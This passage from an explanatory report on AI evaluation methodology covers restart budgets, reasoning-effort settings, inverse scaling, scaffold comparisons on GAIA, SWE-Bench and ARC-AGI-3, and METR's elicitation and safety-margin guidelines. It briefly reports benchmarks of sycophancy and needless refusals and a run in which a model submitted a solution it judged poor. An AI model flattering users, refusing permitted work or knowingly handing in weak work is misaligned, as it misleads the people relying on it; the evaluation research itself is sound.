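| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9 to 10 million |

The two benchmarks at the top of the table consist of questions that a model can answer in one go, so even a short run can succeed. On the other three, the model must explore files or run programs before it can submit anything, and splitting the budget among too many runs leaves every run unfinished. The differences at the bottom of the table are small. On FrontierMath, 2.8 points is about two problems out of the 72 that the six models attempted between them.

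On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from restarting. They seem to make better use of a long run, and they fail fewer tasks that they could solve on another attempt.

The figures for the question benchmarks overstate the advantage of short runs. The single long run and the ten short runs had the same total token budget, but they probably didn't use the same number of tokens. Nearly all runs without feedback on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench stopped before using up their tokens because the model repeated itself. A single run that settles on a wrong answer leaves most of its budget unused, while ten runs can settle on ten answers. The result shows that restarting helps a model get past an answer it has settled on, but not that short runs get more out of the same number of tokens.

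McFadyen and colleagues also pooled the runs with and without feedback for this comparison, reasoning that a model's first submission comes before any feedback. But they credited the first correct submission, which often came after the model's first attempt. The 41.7% for one long run is about halfway between the 33% without feedback and the 50% with it. Five of the ten short runs also had feedback from the answer key, so 60.6% is well above what a user without an answer key could expect.

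Judging errors explain little of the 19-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam. The judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check against two stronger judges. Ten runs with about ten submissions each give it about 100 chances to accept a wrong answer, which could add at most about five points to the gain. The 28-point gain on HealthBench is less certain, because noisy judging inflates the best of ten runs even more than the best of three submissions.

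The scaling curve can help an evaluator choose how to divide a budget. In the earlier example, the chance of success was 20% by 1 million tokens, 40% by 2 million, still 40% by 5 million and 60% by 10 million. With 10 million tokens in total and a reliable checker, the options compare as follows:

| Division of 10 million tokens | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One run of 10 million | 60% |
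| Two runs of 5 million | 64% |
| Five runs of 2 million | 92% |
| Ten runs of 1 million | 89% |

If the earliest success had come at 3 million tokens, the last two rows would be zero. A few long pilot runs are therefore worth doing first to find out how many tokens a success usually takes. The evaluator can then set the length of the remaining runs based on that.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

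A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that an older one couldn't, because it needs fewer tokens, or because it fails less often on tasks that both can solve. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solved in at least two runs. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needed on those tasks, and reliability is the share of runs in which it solved them.

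They regressed each measure on the model's release date and the task's difficulty. The table gives the fitted change from the oldest model to the newest for a task of average difficulty. "Unclear" means the change wasn't statistically significant.

| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Output tokens per solved task | Reliability, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | unclear | +61 |
| Capture-the-flag exercises | +49 | −75% | +22 |
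| TerminalBench | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | unclear | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | −49% | unclear |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, and reliability improved on five. Extra attempts can make up for low reliability but not for a lack of reach. An evaluator who tests each model only once can't tell whether a higher score came from better reach or better reliability.

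Comparing token use across models is difficult because newer models solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tasks that every model had solved. The token savings remained on all four benchmarks that had shown them, although they shrank from 75% to 60% on the capture-the-flag exercises. Only four FrontierMath tasks qualified, too few for the check.

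Reach and reliability are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Suppose a task counts as within reach if a model solves it at least twice in ten runs. A model that succeeds in 10% of runs has only a 26% chance of meeting that threshold, so the task will usually count as out of reach. A newer model that succeeds in 40% of runs has a 95% chance. The difference would look like a gain in reach, although the older model could already do the task. Some of the measured gain in reach is probably improved reliability of this kind, and more runs per task would reduce the error. The trends are also based on six models from two companies, except on the security exercises, which ten models took.

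### Higher reasoning settings don't always raise scores

McFadyen and colleagues kept the reasoning setting high throughout, so their curves don't show what happens when an evaluator changes it. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, published results for one model at many settings. The model accepts an effort value b from 1 to 100 in its prompt. In training, the developer deducted a penalty from the model's reward for each reasoning token, and multiplied the penalty by

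k(b) = k₀ exp(−(b − b_min)/τ),

so that it became exponentially smaller as the requested effort rose. The constants k₀ and τ set its overall size and how quickly it shrinks, and b_min is the lowest effort value used in training. The setting therefore changes how long the model tends to reason, but it doesn't guarantee or limit a number of tokens. It also means that one developer's "high" has no fixed relation to another's. In DeepSeek's own public service, "high" is 75 and "low" is 50.

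Raising the effort from 25 to 100 took about 2.5 times as many output tokens. The score rose from 66.0% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, and from 82.4% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Most of the gain was reached at an effort of 60 to 80, which used less than half as many tokens as the maximum. The final step to 100 made the agent's runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long and added little to the scores.

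In an appendix to the report, DeepSeek ran both coding benchmarks in three scaffolds each. In all six combinations, every increase in the effort setting made the runs longer. Scores rose overall, but in most combinations they levelled off or dipped at some intermediate settings, whereas the main text describes accuracy as rising steadily with effort on software tasks. Some of the dips may be noise. DeepSeek ran each Terminal-Bench task only three times in a separate comparison at maximum effort, and if it did the same here, a fall of a point or two would mean little. The same change of setting also added different amounts of work in different scaffolds, so an evaluator can't assume that a curve measured in one scaffold will hold in another.

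The results were smoother on eight reasoning and knowledge benchmarks without a coding scaffold, where no score was lower at the highest setting than at the lowest. The gains ranged from 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions that the model already answered well, to 40.3 points on very hard competition mathematics. The developer reported these figures for its own model, which it had specifically rewarded during training for using the setting well.

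### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. In the simplest, the prompt mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, then gives as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. First, they told the model how hard to think and how many tokens to use. Second, they let the model choose the length, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

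With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, whether or not it chose the length itself. When the prompt contained five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but only when it chose the length itself. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable. When the distractions were pieces of Python code, o3 did better with a larger requested budget, while Opus 4 fell to about 80%. In their written reasoning, models considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

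R1's longest answers may be its worst even if length itself does no harm, because a model that gets confused is likely both to write more and to be wrong. Opus 4's fall is stronger evidence that extra reasoning does harm, because Gema and colleagues set the effort themselves. But their prompt used words such as "ultrathink", which may have led the model to treat the questions as tricks.

The effect also depends on the task. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. When models had to predict grades from several pieces of information, longer reasoning led some of them to rely more on plausible but irrelevant factors, and including a few solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that extra reasoning can also lower performance on questions that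 depend mainly on knowledge, presumably because a model can't work out a fact it never learned.

The models in these experiments date from 2025, and newer ones may resist such distractions better. But an evaluator can't use a curve that credits any correct submission to rule out a decline, because that curve can't fall. To check for a decline, the evaluator has to test at least one lower reasoning setting and score the model's final answer. If a lower setting does better, the evaluator should confirm the difference on held-out tasks, because choosing the best of several settings inflates the score just as choosing the best of several prompts does.

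## Comparing scaffolds on the same model and tasks

A scaffold combines several kinds of elicitation effort, so replacing it can change the prompt, the tools, the number of model calls and the model's memory all at once. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell how much of the 9.5-point gap comes from the way Claude Code works and how much from a different budget, different tools or luck.

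### What to hold fixed

A controlled comparison changes only the scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares scaffolds on medical tasks, keeps everything else the same: the tasks, the exact model version, the software that serves the model, the context window (the most text the model can take in at once), the time limit and the random seeds. Any extra call to the model, such as one that summarises earlier steps, counts towards the budget. Otherwise a scaffold with a planner and a reviewer would get extra computation that wasn't counted.

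Tools are harder to classify, because the scaffold both describes them to the model and runs them. An evaluator who wants to know whether planning before acting helps should give every scaffold the same tools. Someone choosing between two finished products should leave each with its own tools and attribute any difference in scores to the whole product. Alternating between the scaffolds during testing is also sensible, so that an outage or unannounced change at the model's provider affects both.

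### How many runs and how many tasks

One run per task is rarely enough to compare scaffolds. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing a single scaffold option moved GPT-4o's score between 40.0% and 66.7% on 15 simulated customer-service tasks. But rerunning one unchanged combination of model and scaffold turned two of the 15 tasks from failures into successes, a 13-point difference from chance alone.

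Suppose two scaffolds each attempt the same m tasks T times. The standard error of the difference between their scores is about

√((σ² + 2w/T) / m),

where σ² measures how much the true difference between the scaffolds varies from task to task, and w is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single run with success rate p. With 86 tasks, σ = 0.3 and w = 0.12, the standard error is 6.2 points with one run per task and 4.4 with three. It can't fall below 3.2, however many runs the evaluator adds, because more runs don't make the tasks more representative. Running 344 tasks once gives 3.1 points, while running 86 tasks four times, which takes the same number of runs, gives 4.2.

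Evaluators usually estimate this error with a bootstrap. A program draws 86 tasks at random from the 86, with repeats allowed, and takes all the runs of each drawn task from both scaffolds. It computes the difference in scores, then repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% interval. The program has to draw tasks rather than individual runs because, as *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) explains, attempts at one task share its goal, tools and environment. Treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. When the same paper's agent repeated a set of customer-service tasks three days later with nothing changed, the difference in scores was zero, with an interval from −7.0 to +7.3 points.

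If an evaluator cares only about one fixed set of tasks, the only uncertainty that matters is random variation between runs. In that case, each scaffold needs about 16s²/g² runs of the benchmark for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference g, where s is the standard deviation of the score between runs (*Identical Runs, Different Results*, 2026). If s is 3 points and g is 4, each scaffold needs about nine runs.

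Testing whether a scaffold helps one model more than another takes even more data. Suppose a scaffold adds 15 points for model A and 5 for model B, each with a standard error of 4.4. A's gain is significant and B's isn't, but this doesn't show that the gains differ. The difference between them is 10 points. If the errors are independent, its standard error is 6.2 and its 95% interval runs from −2 to 22. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction and test it directly.

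The answer can also depend on the scale. Going from 50% to 60% is a bigger gain in percentage points than going from 90% to 94%, but a smaller gain in log-odds (0.41 against 0.55), the scale that most such tests use.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, carried out a comparison of this kind, with hypotheses and an analysis plan published before the data came in. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next. Five models attempted each question three times in each of three scaffolds:

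- ReAct, the plain loop of acting and reading the result.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which one role plans, another uses the tools, and a third checks the answer and can send it back.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a full plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The table gives the gap between the best and worst scaffold for each model, in percentage points. A software fault ended some runs early, so Starace reported the gaps both counting those runs as wrong and excluding them.

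| Model | Level 1, all runs | Level 1, faulty runs removed | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, faulty runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 14.0 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.7 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Starace had predicted a gap of at least 10 points for at least one model at Level 1, and Haiku's results confirmed this. The small gaps are less meaningful, because the best of three scores is higher than the worst even when the scaffolds are equally good. Judging by the intervals for pairs of scaffolds, chance alone would produce a gap of about four points for GPT-5.5 at Level 2. None of the pairwise differences between scaffolds is significant for that model. Starace notes that the interval for GPT-5.5's gap excludes zero, but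 intervals for this kind of gap nearly always do, because the highest score minus the lowest can't be negative.

The fault arose when Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library couldn't read. It ended 314 runs, all with Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Removing these runs raises Opus's Level 2 score with Planner-Actor-Rater from 69.8% to 83.7%. Its ReAct score stays at 55.8%, which produces the 28-point gap.

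That figure assumes the lost runs would have succeeded as often as the others. They probably wouldn't have, because the error tended to occur after the scaffold had cleared earlier web links from a long run, and long runs are more common on hard questions. If none of the lost runs had succeeded, the gap would be 14 points. The true gap is probably between the two figures.

Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete, all of them involving Claude models. Starace had planned to switch reasoning on but left it off to save money. People often use these models with reasoning on, and a model that reasons may plan without being told to, so a planning scaffold could help less in practice.

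A more serious problem is that the baseline, ReAct, had different tools. It had a browser that the model operated page by page, while the two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of the loop and the tools. Only the comparison between the two planning scaffolds isolates the effect of structure. The differences in points at Level 2, counting all runs, were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets.

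| Model | Planner-Actor-Rater minus ReAct (different tools) | Planner-Actor-Rater minus planner-then-executor (same tools) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +11.2 (2.3 to 20.2) | +20.2 (11.6 to 28.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +9.7 (−0.4 to 19.8) | +2.3 (−4.7 to 9.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +14.0 (6.2 to 22.1) | +4.3 (−1.6 to 10.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | +5.8 (−1.2 to 12.8) | −10.9 (−18.6 to −3.5) |
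| GPT-5.5 | +1.6 (−5.8 to 9.3) | −4.3 (−8.9 to 0.8) |

Opus did about equally well in both scaffolds when it had the same tools, so its 28-point gap could come largely from the web tools. Haiku and Gemini are better evidence that a scaffold's structure matters, because Haiku did much worse when it had to follow a plan written in advance, while Gemini did better.

### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

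Starace also predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, but concluded that the results contradicted this. An interaction test found that the effect of the scaffold differed between models (p < 0.0001). With the faulty runs removed, the gap between scaffolds shrinks from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus at Level 1, but not at Level 2, where Opus has the largest gap.

The interaction is convincing, but the evidence about its direction is weak. At Level 2, the intervals for Opus (21 to 36 points) and Haiku (17 to 36) overlap almost completely. When all runs count, Haiku has the larger gap. In the comparison with the same tools, Haiku's difference is far larger than Sonnet's or Opus's, as Starace predicted. Gemini's 11 points are the best remaining evidence against the prediction, since Gemini was one of the strongest models in the study.

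Published scores seem to support the prediction. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected SWE-bench results by scaffold and found a range of 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (33.6% to 53.6%) but only 4.4 points for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 (73.2% to 77.6%). However, different teams produced these scores under different conditions, and a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to improve, so this source doesn't settle the question either.

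At Level 2, planner-then-executor with Gemini was the most accurate combination, at 86.0%, and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. Sonnet in Planner-Actor-Rater cost $1.20 per correct answer, partly because the software fault made some runs fail.

### Claude Code and Codex against simple scaffolds

In February 2026, METR tested whether Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, bring out much more of a model's ability than a general-purpose scaffold, as one might expect given how much work engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI have put into them. METR measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

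METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Triframe is METR's own scaffold, in which an advisor suggests a strategy before every action, several copies of the model propose actions, and other copies rate the proposals. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

A bootstrap share is the fraction of resampled task sets on which one scaffold comes out ahead. Claude Code's share was 50.7%, so the data don't favour either scaffold in that comparison. Codex's share was 14.5%, and it was behind or level in the rest, so the data lean towards Triframe. If the resampled differences roughly follow a normal curve, Codex's result was about one standard error below Triframe's. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) converts such shares into a two-sided p-value by doubling the share or its remainder, whichever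 is smaller. This gives 0.99 for Claude Code and 0.29 for Codex, both far above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The share doesn't show how large a difference the test could have missed. If the standard error of the ratio between the two horizons were a factor of 1.5, a share near 50% would be compatible with Claude Code more than doubling the horizon or cutting it by more than half. Large tests can miss moderate differences too. *OpenGameEval* (2026) gave each model 16 attempts at each of 84 programming tasks, but the true difference between a typical pair of models had to be 9.2 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

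To support a claim that two scaffolds perform equally well, an evaluator has to choose in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. METR made the weaker claim that the specialised scaffolds don't make a huge difference for these two models, which is a reasonable reading of the results.

METR also checked several ways the test might have been unfair to the commercial products. It read transcripts of tasks on which the products did unusually badly and corrected the score where the grader had rejected right answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. Claude Code's success rate was still rising at the original limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

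The comparison has other limits. METR tested plain GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version tuned for coding, which may suit Codex better. METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that the opposite holds for GPT-5, so METR apparently compared each commercial product with the stronger of its two scaffolds for that model. That makes the test demanding, but fair for judging whether METR's published figures are too low.

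Claude Code and Codex are also designed for work with a person who checks in regularly, but METR's tasks have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 reached the last step of its plan, identified its solution as not very good, and submitted it anyway.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The largest scaffold effect among these cases is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for one model, 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness.

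In the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter adds two features of OpenAI's service, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations (compaction).

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained why these features matter. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages when the text passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

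The two headline scores for Astra come from different reasoning settings. ARC Prize published results for both scaffolds at all six settings. The table rounds the costs to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
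| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

At the same reasoning setting, the gap between the Standard scaffold and the Provider Adapter ranges from 36 to 81 points. Changing the reasoning setting greatly affects scores in the Standard scaffold but has little effect in the Provider Adapter. The higher-scoring scaffold also cost less in computation at every setting.

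ARC Prize uses the Standard result to compare models from different companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard scaffold.

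OpenAI argues that evaluators should compare models using retained reasoning and compaction, since its products work that way. This is a good argument if the score is meant to show what users get, but it is weaker for comparisons between companies because OpenAI tested the change only on its own models. The Standard ranking may still be right if competing models would gain just as much from similar features, but the common interface puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage if they lose more than others when a scaffold discards their reasoning.

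### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

A leaderboard could still be useful if changing the scaffold moved every score but left the models in the same order. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to support this. Ndzomga used results from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations to test whether a small set of tasks could replace a whole benchmark. In the relevant test, he chose the tasks using results from all scaffolds but one, then predicted how agents using the remaining scaffold would score on the full benchmark.

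The predicted order was right for about 90% of pairs of agents (Kendall's τ of 0.80). The predicted scores were much less accurate, explaining 65% of the variation between agents, compared with 90% when the tested agent's scaffold could also appear in the data used to choose the tasks. These results are for the best task-selection method on each benchmark. Averaged over all methods, the order was right for about 86% of pairs.

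But Ndzomga didn't test whether models keep their order when the scaffold changes. Suppose model A beats model B in one scaffold and loses to it in another. A good subset of tasks would predict both results accurately, even though the ranking had reversed. Most of his benchmarks also included only two scaffolds.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses a reliability measure that is high when different scaffolds rank the same models similarly. It was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research, and 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, where they navigate websites. The 95% intervals are wide (0.63 to 0.95 and 0.004 to 0.58) but don't overlap. Although the ranking on Online Mind2Web depends heavily on the scaffold, Ndzomga's recommended subset of tasks predicted the full ranking well with a new scaffold (rank correlation 0.91).

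### Scaffolds in safety benchmarks

Gringras (2026) found much smaller average effects in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. He tested six models on four benchmarks that measure social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored answers. Before collecting data, he set a margin of two points within which he would treat a scaffold as equivalent to answering directly.

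ReAct lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, as did a scaffold in which a critic reviews the answer. Both differences were statistically significant, but their 90% intervals lay within the margin, so Gringras could conclude that the average effect was negligible. A map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results, lowered the score by 7.3 points.

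The loss may reflect the test format more than the models' safety. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the map-reduce scaffold usually left the answer options out of the parts it passed on. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching matched questions between multiple-choice and open-ended form changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, although he also had to score the two forms differently.

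The average effects are small, but some effects on individual models are large. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Gringras also reports that the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. A percentage this small can still reflect a large gap in average scores, because most of the variation in yes-or-no results comes from differences between questions and models. The average scores in the four conditions were 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%. The differences between them account for only about 0.4% of the variance, even though one score is about seven points lower than the others. By the same calculation, a 28-point gap between two scaffolds would account for about 9%.

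### Why the measured effects differ so much

These tasks depend on the scaffold to very different degrees. ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to learn over many turns, so a scaffold that discards the model's reasoning removes something it needs. GAIA questions require information from the web, and a clumsy browser can prevent a model from finding it. A safety question usually needs only one answer. In the ReAct condition, Gringras's scaffold called the model again only if the model used a tool, which happened in about a quarter of the records. In the rest, the model answered in a single call, and the condition differed from direct prompting in little more than the length of the prompt.

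The quality of the baseline scaffold matters just as much. METR compared the commercial products with scaffolds that already worked well, while OpenAI compared its preferred settings with a scaffold that discarded information. Opus 4.5's 9.5-point gain in Claude Code on SWE-Bench Pro doesn't contradict METR's result for the same model, because the baseline scaffold and the tasks were both different. Pimpale and colleagues found a 29-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet between one simple scaffold and the best public one, and a better simple scaffold would have made it smaller.

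Starace also highlights the largest gap for any model at either level, while Gringras reports averages over six models, in which gains and losses cancel out. Averaging Starace's data in the same way gives a small effect too. With the same tools at Level 2, Planner-Actor-Rater beat planner-then-executor by an average of only 2.3 points across the five models. An evaluator who relied on that average would underestimate the benefit for Haiku by 18 points and choose the worse scaffold for Gemini.

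## Tuning, fine-tuning and judging when enough effort has been spent

Haiku and Gemini did best in different scaffolds, so an evaluator who wants to know how well a model can do has to find the setup that suits it. Staff do most of this work by reading the failed runs, working out what went wrong, changing the prompt, the scaffold or the model, and testing again. They can always try another change, so the evaluator also needs a rule for when to stop.

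### Sorting the failures

Under the elicitation guidelines METR published in March 2024, the evaluator starts with a model that has had some fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, puts it in the best available scaffold and runs it on a set of tuning tasks. The evaluator then reads the failed runs and sorts them by whether a better setup would have prevented the failure.

| Kind of failure | Example | On the tuning tasks | On the held-out set |
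|---|---|---|---|
| Fixable (METR calls it "spurious") | The model waits for a person's approval, although nobody is there | Fix every one | Fix and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Missing ability ("real") | The model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model's summary of its earlier work omits something important, but longer summaries fill up its context | Fix the most common ones, or treat them all as fixable | Leave it as a failure, unless treated as fixable |

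A fixable failure has little to do with the subject of the task, so an attentive person without special expertise can spot and correct it. It also tends to recur in the same direction. For example, if a model always underestimates how many tokens an approach will take, a line in the prompt can correct this. If it guesses too low on some tasks and too high on others, no single line will help, and METR counts the errors as a missing ability. Similarly, every prompt can include a missing fact such as today's date, but not a hint that helps with only one task.

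If a model playing chess finds a good move but surrounds it with commentary that the grader can't parse, the failure is fixable. Misjudging a pawn ending probably shows that the model lacks an ability. If a model runs out of tokens because it redraws the board before every move, stopping it from redrawing would save tokens, but the redrawing may be what keeps its moves legal.

METR's treatment of the held-out set is looser than the usual rule, which is that the evaluator changes nothing after seeing the held-out results. The aim is to estimate what someone could achieve with a moderate amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all of it. For example, if a run failed because a file was missing, someone could replace the file and get past that point. This approach raises scores, and according to METR's *autonomy evals guide*, it may overestimate a model if the evaluator wrongly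 treats some failures as fixable. Counting a failed run as a success is the riskiest option, because the model might have failed later for another reason. Fixing the fault and rerunning the task takes longer but avoids that guess.

METR also lists signs that something has gone wrong. A much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the held-out set suggests the setup fits the tuning tasks too closely. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. Widely varying scores on repeated runs of one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8, may mean that its instructions are ambiguous or that the software sometimes crashes. METR presents all this as reasoned guesses, since it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as described.

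### What METR gained from this work in 2024

At the same time, METR published a first measurement of how much such work adds to performance. It used 195 tasks in 12 groups, including repairing servers, building simple web services and answering GAIA questions. It did not use these tasks when developing its agents.

| Model | Scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 before OpenAI's post-training | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
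| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | METR's most elaborate | 38% ± 6 |

Post-training is the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to continue text. OpenAI's post-training added 26 points, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate scaffold. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. It included adding tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. The final version also generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one that a second model, trained by METR on 8,947 human ratings, rated highest. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

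The 26 points may exaggerate the effect of post-training, because METR spent only a day or two on the prompt for the untrained version of GPT-4. The 8 points may be too low, because METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service and didn't try some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently for such work. That was true of these GPT-4 agents in 2023, but it doesn't hold for every task and scaffold, since OpenAI later tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 with two settings.

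### Turning the gains into a safety margin

METR wanted these figures for setting a safety margin, an allowance for how much later elicitation might raise a measured score. The developer might improve the model before the next evaluation, or someone might steal the weights and improve them. The developer adds the margin to the score and compares the total with the level that requires protective measures.

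The example protocol that METR (2024) published with the guidelines shows how this could work. It groups tasks by how long they take a person: 1 to 4 minutes, 4 to 16 minutes, 16 to 64 minutes and so on. The evaluator averages the success rates within each group and adds up the averages to get a level L. The level corresponds to a task length in hours of

H = 4^L / 60.

A model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks in the first five groups, and on none of the longer ones, has a level of 3.34 and a task length of about 1.7 hours. If the developer expects later elicitation to add 0.5 to the level, the adjusted task length is twice as long (4^0.5 = 2), or about 3.4 hours. A developer who had promised protective measures at three hours would have to introduce them now, even though the measured task length is well below that limit.

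The 0.5 doesn't come from the 2024 study, which reported gains as percentages on a different set of tasks. METR left the relation between elicitation effort and task length for future work. Even on the same tasks, the 8-point gain would be a poor margin. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about zero to 16 points, and a cautious developer would use a figure near the top of that range. Basic training should come before the evaluation, because a margin large enough to cover the 26-point gap between an untrained model and a trained one would make most measurements useless.

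### Two to three engineer-weeks per model

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet each received two to three engineer-weeks of repeated testing and changes. The other models ran in the same scaffolds with at most minor adjustments. The work on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $11,500 to $17,200 per model, assuming 40-hour weeks and the paper's figure of $143.61 an hour for a software engineer's pay.

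Kwa and colleagues call their results a reasonable lower bound. If every model's measured time horizon were too low by the same factor, the slope of the trend would not change. Uneven tuning can change the slope, because part of the rise from one model to the next may then come from the engineers' tuning.

They also read 63 failed runs and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | GPT-4 (November 2023) | o1 |
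|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

A scaffold that interrupts repeated actions might have helped GPT-4 a lot and o1 hardly at all, so an evaluator has to read the failures again for each new model. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early, which includes submitting an answer without checking it. Under METR's guidelines, many such failures count as fixable when the model still has plenty of its budget left, so o1's score may still have had considerable room to rise after weeks of tuning. The size of that gain is hard to estimate because o1 failed on harder tasks than GPT-4 did and might still have failed if it had kept working.

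### Progress per unit of budget and willingness to continue

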